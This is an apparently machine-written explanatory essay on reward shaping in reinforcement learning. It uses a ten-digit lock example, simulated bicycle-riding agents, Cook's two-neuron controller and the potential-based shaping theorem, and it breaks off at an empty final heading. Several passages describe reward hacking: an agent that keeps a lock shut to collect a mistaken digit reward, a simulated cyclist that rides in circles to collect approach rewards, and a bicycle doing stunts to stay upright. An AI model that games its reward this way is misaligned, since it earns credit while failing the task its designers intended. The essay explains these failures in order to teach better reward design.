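# Reward shaping in reinforcement learning, and why a hand-tuned reward can be as hard to write as the policy

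## What reward shaping is and why designers use it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn more of a numerical reward. The designer's simplest choice is to reward only success, for example by giving one point when a robot has stacked two bricks. But a program that starts out moving at random may never stack two bricks by accident, and then it has nothing to learn from. The usual remedy is reward shaping, in which the designer adds smaller rewards for partial progress, such as touching a brick or lifting it.

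Those extra rewards encode the designer's knowledge of how to do the task. If that knowledge is faulty, or the designer turns it into numbers carelessly, the program learns something other than the task. Even when the knowledge is good, there may be little left for the program to learn. A reward that works may therefore be as hard to write as the behaviour it is supposed to produce.

### A lock with ten digits

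Suppose a program has to open a lock with a ten-digit combination, where each digit is 0, 1, 2 or 3. The program is the agent. At each step, its state is the digits it has entered so far, and its action is the next digit it enters. After the tenth digit, the lock opens or stays shut and the agent starts again. Each such run is an episode. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. Before learning, the agent's policy is to pick every digit at random.

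Suppose the designer pays 1 when the lock opens and 0 at every other step. That is a sparse reward: a reward for success only. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, and later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, opening the lock on the tenth step is worth 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, as seen from the start. Discounting therefore makes opening the lock sooner worth more. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, includes an exercise about a maze robot that earns 1 for escaping, without any discounting, and shows no improvement. One fault in that design is that the robot earns as much for escaping after ten thousand steps as after ten.

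The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, and V* is the value function of the best policy. For the lock, V* is γ^(9−k) when the first k digits are correct, so it rises from 0.39 at the start to 1 when only the last digit remains. After any wrong digit, V* is zero. Under the random policy, the value at the start is less than one two-millionth.

When rewards are sparse, an agent learns almost nothing from its failures. The lock has 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and only one opens it. An agent guessing at random needs about 727,000 episodes for an even chance of opening it once. Until it does, every return is zero, even for an attempt with nine correct digits. Ten decisions is also a short task. Martin (2004) observed in *The Essential Dynamics Algorithm* that in longer tasks, the probability that a random starting policy reaches the goal can be "vanishingly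 small". Li, Huang and Sun (2025), in *Shaping Sparse Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, still describe the rewards in many real settings as exceedingly sparse.

Suppose the designer also gives a reward of 1 for each correct digit, as soon as the agent enters it. The agent can then find the first digit before working on the second. Each digit takes at most four tries, so the whole lock takes at most forty, and twenty-five on average, instead of a search through a million combinations. The agent needs even fewer tries if it works on several digits at once.

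Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that shaping helps because it shortens the reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. With a longer horizon, more decisions come between an action and its reward, so the reward is weaker evidence about that action. If actions have deterministic outcomes, an agent with A actions to choose from and a horizon of H steps has up to A^H sequences of actions to compare. For the lock with a sparse reward, that is 4¹⁰ sequences. Rewarding every digit reduces the horizon to one step, so the agent compares only four options for each of the ten digits. Laud and DeJong also prove that a simple algorithm can learn from an amount of experience that grows exponentially with the horizon but does not depend on the total number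 of states.

### What the designer has to know

To reward each correct digit in the lock example, the designer must write the combination into the reward function. The policy that opens the lock is those same ten digits entered in order, so learning it gives the designer nothing new. The sparse reward requires much less knowledge, because anyone can recognise an open lock without knowing the combination.

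V* has the same property. Someone who could look up V* for every state could open the lock on the first attempt by choosing the digit that leads to the higher value at each step. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives the example of building an informative reward from a near-optimal value function, but a designer who has such a function has nearly solved the task.

A shaping reward based on wrong knowledge can also do harm. If the designer misremembers the fourth digit, the agent earns 1 for entering the wrong digit on the fourth step and 1 for opening the lock on the tenth. With γ = 0.9, the discounted values of these rewards from the start are 0.73 and 0.39. The agent can't earn both, so the better it learns, the more reliably it enters a combination that leaves the lock shut. Earning high reward in a way that fails the task the designer intended is called reward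 hacking.

In most tasks, unlike opening a combination lock, the designer can measure progress without knowing the solution. The standard example is distance to a target. Martin trained a simulated robot arm with five joints, mounted on a Segway base that balances like an upside-down pendulum. At each moment, the policy had to turn fourteen numbers, the current angles, positions and velocities, into five joint torques. Martin based the shaping reward only on the sum of the squared errors in the joint angles, and used high-school trigonometry to find which angles put the hand in the right place. The reward didn't specify any torques or how to keep the arm from hitting its own base. After three or four minutes of simulated time, the arm stayed in the air without hitting itself or the base. After half an hour, it reached most goals from most starting positions, though it still swayed slowly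 around the target.

So the reward here contained much less than the policy, but Martin also supplied knowledge in other ways. The algorithm learned a model of how the arm moves, and Martin chose the quantities from which it built that model and the policy. Straight-line distance can also be a misleading reward. If a wall stands between a robot and its target, the robot must first move away from the target to get around it, so a robot rewarded for getting closer stays against the wall. The designer can correct this by measuring distance along the open route, but then has to know the route. As the measure of progress becomes more accurate, it gets closer to V* and contains more of the solution.

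### The goal and the hints

The task metric is the measure of success the designer cares about, such as whether the lock is open. Shaping rewards are extra rewards for partial progress. The agent trains on the shaped reward function, which combines the two into a single number. The return under this function can be high while the task metric is zero, as with the misremembered digit.

Designers use reward shaping because the task metric alone can give the agent too little feedback to learn from easily. According to *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023), a sparse reward is often easy to specify accurately but hard to learn from, while a dense reward, which gives feedback at many steps, is easier to learn from but harder to get right. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* notes that many different reward functions lead to the same best performance on a task.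 The designer tries to find one of these from which the agent learns quickly.

*Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) uses "reward engineering" for writing the initial reward function and "reward shaping" for later changes that speed up learning without altering the best policy. Many researchers use "shaping" more loosely, for any added reward for progress, whether or not it alters the best policy (a mathematical condition separates the two cases). The looser sense is more useful for describing what designers do, since they often can't tell in advance which kind they have written.

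Sutton and Barto advise against putting hints in the reward, which should express what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. In their example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre, because it might find a way to capture pieces but lose the game. They recommend putting knowledge about how to play in the agent's initial policy or value function instead.

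The line between "what" and "how" is less sharp than the chess example suggests. The same chapter mentions, with approval, researchers who taught a robot to walk by rewarding it at each step in proportion to its forward motion. That reward is the task metric if the goal is to walk forward, but it is a hint, and possibly a bad one, if the goal is to reach a door. The designer also needs just as much knowledge to follow the advice, since a good initial value function for the lock already encodes the combination. But the advice puts the designer's guesses where further learning can correct them.

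### From pigeons to robots

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. *Functional equation modeling of adaptive operant-control systems via Matkowski fixed point theory* reports that in 1943 the American psychologist B. F. Skinner planned to use trained pigeons to guide missiles. Skinner and his colleagues also tried to teach a pigeon to bowl by swiping a wooden ball with its beak. They waited for a swipe they could reward, but none came. So they began to reward anything remotely like one, at first just looking at the ball, and then only closer and closer approximations. Within minutes the pigeon was knocking the ball against the walls of its box.

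*Shaping* (Parr, 2024), a university lecture slide deck, uses the example of teaching a dog to fetch slippers. The trainer first rewards the dog for going into the closet on command, then only for going in and approaching the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them.

Robotics researchers took up shaping in the 1990s. According to Laud and DeJong's short history, Dorigo and Colombetti (1993) used it to pass a trainer's suggestions to a small mobile robot, Mataric (1994) applied successive levels of it to a robot that learned to forage, and Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used a shaping reward to teach a simulated cyclist to ride towards a goal.

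The meaning of "shaping" changed between animal training and reinforcement learning. Skinner kept changing what earned the reward as the pigeon improved, whereas designers of learning programs often fix the extra rewards before training starts. Parr remarks that constant adjustment may be practical, even satisfying, with a pet or a child, but doubts that it is practical or desirable with a robot. A trainer who sees a pigeon doing something useless can withhold the grain, but the designer of a fixed reward function has to foresee the useless behaviour, or discover it after a training run and rewrite the reward.

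### Three readings of the claim

The claim that a reward can be as hard to write as the policy has more than one meaning, and evidence for one meaning may not support another.

The claim that a hand-tuned reward can be as hard to write as the policy may mean that a reward that makes the task learnable must contain as much information about the solution as the policy does. This is true of the lock but looks false of Martin's arm. However, *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping* adds that designing a good reward requires understanding both the task and how the agent learns. Someone who hand-writes a controller, a program that chooses the actions directly, needs no knowledge of learning algorithms.

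The claim may instead be about labour. A reward can contain very little knowledge and still take weeks to get right, because the designer has to balance its parts against one another. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent with a main task and up to three further requirements, one of which is to stay out of lava. Each requirement enters the reward as a weighted penalty, and the search tried seven values for each weight. One requirement therefore gives 7 settings to train and compare, two give 49, and three give 343. This growth is its evidence that reward engineering does not scale as control problems become more complex. Grid search is a particularly laborious way to find weights, though, and according to the same work, expert knowledge or a better search can relieve part of the burden. In the lock example, by contrast, the shaped reward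 contains the entire solution but takes a minute to write.

The claim may instead mean that some more direct way of specifying the behaviour would have taken less work than writing the reward. The designer could have written a controller, recorded a demonstration (an example of the task being done, from which the agent can learn), or watched the agent's attempts and judged which were better. For the lock, one demonstration reveals all ten digits. For an arm with five joints and a moving base, writing a controller requires working out the torques, and recording a demonstration requires someone who can make the arm do the task. Which method takes the least work depends on what the designer knows and can demonstrate, so the methods have to be compared task by task.

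## Riding a bicycle: shaped rewards and a hand-written controller

Researchers have tried both a shaped reward and a hand-written controller for riding a simulated bicycle. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance and then to ride to a goal. Cook (2004), in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle*, wrote a controller that fits in two lines of algebra, after failing to produce normal riding with a reward. The bicycles and goals differed, so the contrast is weaker evidence against reward design than it appears.

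### Learning not to fall

Randløv and Alstrøm's agent first had to stay upright for 1,000 seconds, long enough to ride 2.8 km. Randløv describes the set-up in *Learning Macro-Actions in Reinforcement Learning*. At each step the agent receives five numbers: the angle and turning speed of the handlebars, and the angle, speed and acceleration of the bicycle's lean. It then chooses one of nine combinations of how hard to twist the handlebars and how far to shift the rider's weight to one side.

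The reward for balancing is −1 when the bicycle falls and 0 at every other step. This is as sparse as the reward for opening the lock and gives no hint about how to ride, but it works because a beginner falls almost at once. Martin, who tried the same task with the algorithm that also trained the robot arm, found that a bicycle falls after 1.74 seconds on average if the rider does nothing. A longer ride also has a higher return, because discounting makes a later fall count for less. With Randløv's discount factor of 0.99 and steps of a hundredth of a second, as in Martin's simulator, a fall one second away counts as −0.37 and a fall two seconds away as −0.13. The lock's reward does not reflect partial progress in this way, since nine correct digits give no reward.

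The learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it calculates how far off the last estimate was:

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here r is the reward the agent has just received, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action. The algorithm moves Q(s, a) by a fraction of this error, which Randløv set at one half. It also corrects the estimates for earlier steps, multiplying the correction by γλ for each step back. Randløv set λ to 0.95, so γλ is about 0.94. Suppose all the estimates are zero and the bicycle falls. The estimate for the last action drops to −0.5, and the estimate for the action eleven steps earlier drops to about −0.25. The agent tends to choose actions with high estimates, so it begins to avoid those that came before a fall.

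Some of those actions may have been good. In *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"), Randløv (1998) gives the example of an agent that turns the handlebars a little one way, then the other, then back, and falls. The punishment doesn't show which turn caused the fall and which ones helped. The agent can only find out by riding many times. In one run, the longest of the first 151 rides was 7 metres. Later in training, the agent could ride 30 or 40 metres at a time.

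The sources disagree about how many rides the agent needed to master balancing. Randløv's Danish article gives an average of about 500 across forty agents, while Martin and Cook both give 1,700. The agents may have differed, since the Danish article describes learning with neural networks and *Learning Macro-Actions* describes a lookup table. Either way, the agent learned to balance from a reward that was easy to write.

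### Paying for approach

The goal was 1,000 metres away, so arriving takes much longer than falling. At 2.8 metres per second, the ride takes about six minutes, or about 36,000 steps of 0.01 seconds each. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 for arriving would be worth about 10⁻¹⁵⁶ at the start. A discount factor closer to 1 would help, but an agent that rides in no particular direction would still have to find the goal by chance.

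So Randløv and Alstrøm added shaping. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model using a Reinforcement Learning Approach* (2024) describes their design as two neural networks, one to balance and one to steer towards the target. For steering, the natural hint is to reward getting closer to the goal. In the study notes *Reward Shaping*, FF (2021) explains how this hint failed. The agent earned a reward whenever it got closer to the goal and received no penalty for riding away, so it earned more by riding in a circle than by going to the goal.

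Suppose the designer gives the agent one point for each metre it moves closer to the goal and deducts nothing when it moves away. Riding straight to the goal earns 1,000 points and ends the episode. If the agent instead rides in a circle 60 metres across, each lap takes it 60 metres closer to the goal and then 60 metres further away, so it earns 60 points and ends up where it began. After seventeen laps, which take about nineteen minutes, it has 1,020 points, more than the straight ride earns, and it can keep circling to earn more.

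The straight ride earns 2.8 points a second and the circle averages only 0.9, so with steep discounting, an agent that could already steer would do better to ride towards the goal. But an agent that has only learned to balance may be riding in a curve anyway. It earns reward for the half of each lap when it approaches the goal, and it isn't penalized for riding away during the other half.

The remedy is to charge for retreat at the same rate. Each lap then earns 60 points and loses 60. If d₀ is the distance to the goal at the start and d_T the distance at the end, the payments over a whole ride add up to

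(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_{T−1} − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

All the distances in between cancel, so the agent can't gain points by going in a loop. This depends on the size of the penalty for retreating. At half a point per metre, each lap would still earn 30 points. At two points per metre, each lap would lose 60, but the agent would also lose points on any necessary detour around an obstacle. A theorem published the following year gives the general rule, including the adjustment for discounting.

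The designer was right that being closer to the goal is better, and could know this without knowing anything about riding a bicycle. The mistake was in how the designer turned this hint into numbers. Finding that mistake requires thinking about how an agent could earn the reward other than by riding to the goal.

Penalizing movement away from the goal removes the net reward for circling but doesn't make it negative. With no discounting, an agent that spirals towards the goal for 7 km gets the same 1,000 points as one that rides straight there. According to Martin, Randløv's agents rode roughly like this. They took 4,200 episodes to reach the goal for the first time and tended to ride in circles that drifted towards it, covering about 7 km to get 1 km. The balancing reward couldn't have straightened their path, since it is the same for a curve as for a straight line.

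Martin's own shaping reward penalised the agent at every moment by the square of the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, plus ten times the square of the lean angle. If the angles are in radians, steady circling far from the goal brings an average direction penalty of about 3.3 per unit of time, and riding straight at the goal brings none. Martin compares this reward to the common-sense advice to stay upright and head towards the goal. The agent fell between 40 and 60 times before it could ride without falling, and after one such ride it consistently took a nearly direct route. These results can't be attributed to the reward alone, because Martin also used a different learning algorithm, which built a model of how the bicycle moves.

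### A controller in two lines

Cook simulated a bicycle from two wheels, a frame and a front fork, and let people ride it with a keyboard. He found that to turn right he had to push the handlebars to the left. He had expected the simulator to be easy for anyone who could ride a real bicycle, and at first he suspected a bug. Pushing the handlebars left moves the point where the front wheel touches the ground to the left, so the bicycle leans to the right, and the lean makes it turn right.

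Cook recorded the human riders' rides and looked for correlations, but learned little from them. The torque on the handlebars correlated well with the rate of turning, which seemed to solve the problem, but the causal direction was wrong. A controller has to adjust the torque in response to the lean. Cook learned much more by asking the riders to describe what they were doing. They had all found that they needed to watch the angle of the lean and concentrate on controlling it.

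He turned that advice into a network of two artificial neurons, each a unit that adds up its inputs with fixed weights:

desired lean = σ(c₁ × (desired heading − heading))

torque = c₂ × (desired lean − lean) − c₃ × (rate of change of lean)

The function σ limits the desired lean, so the bicycle doesn't tip too far. The constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ depend on the bicycle, though Cook found that their exact values mattered little.

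Suppose c₁ is 0.5 and the bicycle is upright but has to turn 20 degrees to the right. The first neuron sets the desired lean to 10 degrees to the right. The second neuron pushes the handlebars left, and the bicycle starts to lean. As it leans faster, the last term weakens the push, which keeps the lean from overshooting. Once the bicycle has turned 10 degrees, the desired lean is only 5 degrees. The bicycle is now leaning more than that, so the torque reverses and begins to bring it upright.

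The controller worked almost immediately. It could follow a series of waypoints and ride at a range of speeds, although speed was not among its inputs. It also outperformed the people whose advice it used. None of them had learned to ride in a precise direction, so their demonstrations would have been poor examples to copy. The controller did not dampen the wobbles that arise in very slow riding or sharp turns, and Cook thought that doing so would probably take a third neuron.

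*Replicating 'It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle'* implements the controller in a new simulation. It also notes a small inconsistency in Cook's paper, where the text describes the second neuron's output feeding back into itself but the equations don't include this feedback.

### Cook's attempts with a reward

Before writing the two-neuron controller, Cook tried to make the bicycle ride by specifying a measure of success. At each moment, his program simulated pushing the handlebars left, pushing them right, and leaving them alone. Each simulation then left the handlebars untouched until the bicycle crashed. The program chose the option that scored best on whatever criterion he had set.

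When Cook rewarded staying upright, the bicycle stayed up at almost zero speed by doing stunts with its front wheel, such as spinning the handlebars in full circles. The simulator allowed this because the front wheel could pass through the frame and there were no brake cables to twist. He then rewarded speed, and the bicycle gained a little with each swoop from side to side. When he rewarded riding in a straight line, it rode very straight but quickly fell over, because it would have had to swerve to stay up.

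Cook considered combining these criteria with weights, but remarked that the question would then become "how long it will take us to learn how to program the controller", and went on to write the policy instead. The remark expresses, in terms of human effort, the claim that a hand-tuned reward can be as hard to write as the policy.

Cook's experiment is narrower than reinforcement learning in general. In effect, the program performed one round of improvement on a policy of never touching the handlebars, and it judged every action as if the rider would do nothing afterwards. That may explain why it failed to ride in a straight line. A bicycle that has fallen gets no more reward for riding straight, so an agent that could plan a series of corrections would have a reason to accept a small swerve to stay upright. The stunts are harder to blame on the method, because Cook notes that this single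 round already gave an optimal policy for the goal of not falling. The reward left out everything else that people mean by riding.

### Different bicycles, different goals

Cook compares his controller with Randløv and Alstrøm's agent, which took 1,700 practice rides and even after training showed "rather drunken behavior at best". The two projects differed in ways that affect this comparison.

| | Randløv and Alstrøm | Cook |
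|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | Vertical front fork | Realistic fork that helps the bicycle steer itself |
| Controls | Handlebar torque and the rider's weight, in nine combinations | Handlebar torque of any size; no leaning by the rider |
| Goal | Balance for 1,000 seconds, then reach a point 1 km away | Hold any chosen heading, or follow waypoints |
| Who practised | The agent | The people who advised the designer |

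The fork is probably the most important difference. Randløv chose a vertical one because it made the equations of motion easier to derive, although it made the task harder for the agent. Cook says controlling the lean works partly because of his bicycle's realistic geometry, so his two equations might fail on Randløv's. Cook's goal was harder in one way, because the user could change the heading during the ride.

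The number of practice rides is also a poor measure of the designer's work, because a computer can fall off a simulated bicycle 1,700 times while the designer does something else. Cook's controller needed no practice of its own only because he and others had practised beforehand.

Randløv argues that someone who trains an agent by reward doesn't need to know the right actions, only which states are good and which to avoid. That holds for balancing, but to get the agent to ride to the goal, the designers also had to foresee that it might ride in circles. They had to choose the agent's inputs and actions too, and Martin reports that they needed to add the acceleration of the lean to the inputs. Cook had to know that lean controls turning, that torque controls lean, and that turning one way takes torque the other way. He didn't need the equations of motion for his bicycle. But Cook needed to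 know how to ride, while the designers mostly needed to know what to measure and how a learning agent might respond to it.

Martin tested simple controllers on a version of Randløv and Alstrøm's task, which helps with the mismatch between the simulators. As long as the limit on the lean has no effect, Cook's two equations reduce to one weighted sum of the heading error, the lean and the rate of lean. Martin generated 100,000 policies of this general kind, each a weighted sum of the state variables with random weights, and tried each one on thirty rides. On all thirty rides, 549 policies reached the goal, and they rode a median distance of 1,009 metres. When Martin left the acceleration of the lean out of the inputs, 300 policies reached the goal every time.

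So about one random guess in 180 gives a nearly perfect rider, compared with one in 4¹⁰, or about a million, for the lock, where each of the ten digits has only four values. A designer could have rewarded only arrival at the target and found a good policy within a few hundred guesses. Randløv and Alstrøm's agent needed thousands of rides because it had to estimate a value for each action in each state, and Martin argues that for a bicycle those values are complicated even though good policies are simple. *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* reports that later learning algorithms have reached the target without shaping. Much of the trouble with the shaping reward therefore came from the choice of learning method. Still, knowing to search among weighted sums is valuable in itself, and a designer who doesn't know that a short solution exists has less reason to look for one.

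### Tasks with no short solution

The bicycle example shows that saying what one wants isn't always easier than saying how to do it. Cook could write the policy with an afternoon of algebra once he had the right advice, but he never found a reward that produced normal riding. His method depended on conditions that many tasks don't meet. The simulator gave the controller exact values for heading and lean, and a person could learn the task and describe what they were attending to. A robot that has to estimate its lean from a camera image would need many more than two neurons.

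The two-line controller has only been shown to work in simulation, and Cook said he would probably not build a real bicycle robot. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that trains a controller in simulation for use on a real bicycle, using a reward that combines balance, speed and steering. They argue that conventional controllers are sensitive to differences between the model and the actual machine. So some designers still consider a composite reward worth the effort for this task.

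Randløv's Danish article also describes an example at the other extreme, a backgammon agent that Gerald Tesauro of IBM had been training since 1991. Anyone who knows the rules can say who won a game, but nobody could write down a policy that plays like an expert. The agent played more than a million games against itself, and by 1995 it was close to expert strength. In one opening position it chose a different move from the experts, and when people worked out the probabilities, they found its move was better. Many robot tasks fall between backgammon and the bicycle, and on some of them trained robots have outperformed engineers' scripted controllers.

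## Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Penalizing the simulated cyclist for riding away from the goal means it no longer gains net reward by riding in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell generalized this kind of remedy in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They proved that one form of added reward never changes which policy is best, however poor the designer's hint, and that any other form can change it in some environments.

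### Bonuses that the agent pays back

The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s) to express how promising it is. Φ is the potential function. On each move from a state s to the next state s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a more promising state usually earns a bonus, and moving to a less promising one usually brings a penalty. The formula for the added reward includes the discount factor γ because the agent counts later rewards for less. If a designer leaves γ out of the formula, a robot that steps one metre towards its target and then one metre back earns 1 and, a step later, loses 1. An agent that discounts with γ = 0.99 counts the later loss as only 0.99, so the robot gains 0.01 by returning to where it started.

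In the ten-digit lock example, a designer misremembered the fourth digit, gave a reward of 1 for entering it, and so taught the agent to leave the lock shut. Suppose the designer instead uses a potential Φ that is 1 in any state where the agent has just entered that wrong fourth digit and 0 everywhere else. With γ = 0.9, entering the wrong digit adds a reward of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Entering any fifth digit then adds 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is −0.9 when discounted back one step. The two added rewards cancel, so the agent gains nothing from the wrong digit and still receives 1 for opening the lock.

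The same cancellation happens over a whole episode. If the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, and so on up to s_T, its discounted shaping rewards are

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If G is the return from the task reward alone, the return with shaping is therefore

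G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The agent can't influence Φ(s₀), because it hasn't acted yet. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) explains that the other term shrinks to zero if the episode never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. Shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best policy doesn't change.

### Why the ranking of actions stays the same

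The same result holds for individual actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. It equals the expected reward for that action plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state, a relation known as the Bellman equation:

Q*(s, a) = E[R + γ max Q*(s′, a′)]

E is the average over the states to which the action may lead, and the maximum is over the next action a′. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on the 1999 paper, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides. He then adds γΦ(s′) in one place on the right and takes it away in another:

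Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first three terms in the bracket are the shaped reward, R + F. So the quantity Q* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. That equation has only one solution, so Q* − Φ must be the optimal action value under shaping:

Q*_shaped(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

Shaping adds less to the value of a state with a higher potential Φ, because the agent collects the bonus on its way into the state and has less left to collect once it is there. If Φ is minus the distance to the goal and there is no discounting, an agent 100 metres away still has 100 points of shaping to earn, and an agent 10 metres away has only 10. It is easy to get the sign of this change wrong, because a promising state seems to deserve a higher value.

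The subtracted Φ(s) depends only on the state, so it lowers the value of every action in that state by the same amount. Suppose three actions in a state with a potential of 4 are worth 5, 3 and 1. Under shaping they are worth 1, −1 and −3, in the same order and with the same gaps. Klassen notes that the identity also holds for the values under any fixed policy. A policy that falls 2 points short of the best without shaping therefore falls 2 points short with it, so a policy that is nearly optimal for the shaped reward is also nearly optimal for the task.

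### Earning a reward for standing still

Suppose a robot is 10 metres from its target, Φ is minus the distance in metres, and γ is 0.99. If the robot stands still, it receives

0.99 × (−10) − (−10) = 0.1

at every step. This looks like a mistake in the reward, since the robot can go on collecting 0.1 without getting any closer.

A robot that stands still forever, 10 metres from the target, collects a discounted total of 0.1/(1 − 0.99) = 10 in shaping rewards. A robot that walks to the target at one metre per step receives 1.09 for the first step, 1.08 for the second, and so on down to 1.00 for the tenth, which also comes to 10 after discounting. A robot that steps back to 11 metres and stays there loses 0.89 on the first step and then collects 0.11 at each later step, again for a discounted total of 10. In each case the total is −Φ(s₀), as the formula requires, so shaping does not favour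 any of these policies. Only the robot that walks to the target also earns the task reward, which makes its policy the best of the three.

The timing of the rewards does differ. The walking robot collects its 10 points within ten steps, while the robot that stands still has only 6.3 after a hundred. This difference is useful because an agent that is still learning responds to early rewards first, but it is also a danger when the direct path is blocked. The robot then gets +0.1 for standing still and −0.89 for the first step of a detour, so it may stand still for a long time before it learns the detour's value.

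*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that shaping can give small steps a misleading reward, and that this is hard to fix. When potentials are negative and γ is below 1, small steps backwards earn a positive reward. With γ = 0.99, a robot 10 metres from the goal is rewarded for any retreat of less than about 10 centimetres. The designer can make the potentials positive, for example by setting Φ to 20 minus the distance, so that the robot loses 0.1 for standing still at 10 metres. But then it is also penalised for any advance of less than about 10 centimetres. A robot that chooses fifty actions a second and walks at one metre per second moves only 2 centimetres per action, so it loses 0.08 for each step forward, only slightly less than for standing still. A discount factor closer to 1 reduces the problem without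 removing it.

### Where the episode ends

Many training episodes do end, either because the agent reaches a final state or because its time runs out. The leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) then doesn't shrink to zero, and it depends on where the agent finished. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two final states. Entering the first pays a task reward of 0, and entering the second pays 100, so the agent should choose the second. But the designer has given the first a potential of 1,000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of zero, the shaped rewards are

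first state: 0 + 1,000γ

second state: 100 + 10γ

With γ = 0.99 these are 990 and about 110, so the agent learns to choose the wrong one, as it does whenever γ is above 10/99. This happens because the episode ends before a later step subtracts the bonus of 1,000.

Grześ solves this by treating Φ as zero in whatever state the episode ends, even if a time limit ends it. The last move then cancels all the shaping reward the agent has collected, and the two final states yield 0 and 100 again. A state keeps its usual Φ in episodes that continue past it.

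In a training log, this correction can look like a large bonus for failing to reach the target in time. If an episode ends after 100 steps, a robot that stands still 10 metres from its target receives 0.1 for each of the first 99 steps and then 0 − (−10) = 10 on the last. The final reward is needed to bring its discounted total to 10, the same as for a robot that walks to the target.

### Other forms of added reward

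The second half of the theorem covers every F that can't be written as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for any Φ. For each such F, there are transition rules and a task reward for which the best policy for the shaped reward is not the best policy for the task.

Jenner and colleagues compare potentials to height in a landscape, where the net climb between two points is the same by every route. They show that if the total shaping reward is the same along all infinite paths from the same state, the shaping must come from a potential. With any other F, some state has two paths with different totals, say 5 for the first and 2 for the second. Suppose a task gives 1 point more for the second path. An agent trained on the shaped reward still takes the first, because the 3 extra points of shaping outweigh the 1 point of task reward it loses.

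Other forms of shaping can also leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. Giving the agent 1 point for each correct digit of the lock isn't potential-based if the agent never loses the points. An agent that enters nine correct digits ends up with more points than one that enters three, even if neither opens the lock. The best policy from the start is still to open the lock, because the agent can't earn points for the same digit twice and the digits that earn points are the ones that open the lock. But the designer has to know how the lock works to be sure of this.

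Ng and colleagues allow for such cases, since their result assumes that the designer knows nothing further about the environment. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes to a reward that preserve the best policies of a given task. But Jenner and colleagues prove that potentials remain the only safe form of added reward even across a much smaller set of environments, for example when the designer knows that certain moves are impossible. A designer who uses another form has to check the particular environment for loopholes.

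### A perfect hint contains the solution

Any potential function leaves the best policy unchanged, so the designer can choose the one from which the agent learns fastest. If Φ is V*, the value of each state under the best policy, then Φ(s) equals the value of the best action in s. The shaped value of that action is therefore V*(s) − V*(s) = 0, and every worse action has a negative shaped value.

In the lock with γ = 0.9, V* is 0.39 at the start and rises by a factor of 1/0.9 with each correct digit. After shaping, the right first digit gives an immediate reward of 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.39, which is zero. Any other digit makes the lock impossible to open in that episode, so its reward is 0 − 0.39 = −0.39. At the tenth digit, the right choice gives 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong one gives −1. At each step before a mistake, the agent can find the correct digit by trying the four options and keeping the one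 whose reward is zero, without looking more than one step ahead.

In *Explicable Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Devidze, Radanovic and colleagues (2021) call learning under such a reward trivial, because the action with the best immediate result is also the best in the long run. Parr notes that planning with value iteration, which improves an estimate of every state's value in repeated sweeps, then needs only one sweep.

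But someone has to supply V*. In Devidze and colleagues' framework, a teacher computes the optimal value of every action before designing a reward for the agent. This is the clearest case in which the reward is as hard to write as the policy, because a designer who can write down V* and knows where each action leads can already choose the best action in every state.

V* ranks states, but a controller has to choose actions, so a designer who knows V* also needs to know where each action leads to get the policy from it. This is obvious for the lock, but for Martin's robot arm much of the difficulty was finding which torques would move the arm to the desired position. A designer might know roughly how good each position is and leave the agent to work out the torques by trial and error. But V* can also be more complicated than the policy, as Martin's argument about the bicycle suggests. Writing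 a perfect potential for that task would be harder than writing Cook's two-line controller.

### What a rough potential can do

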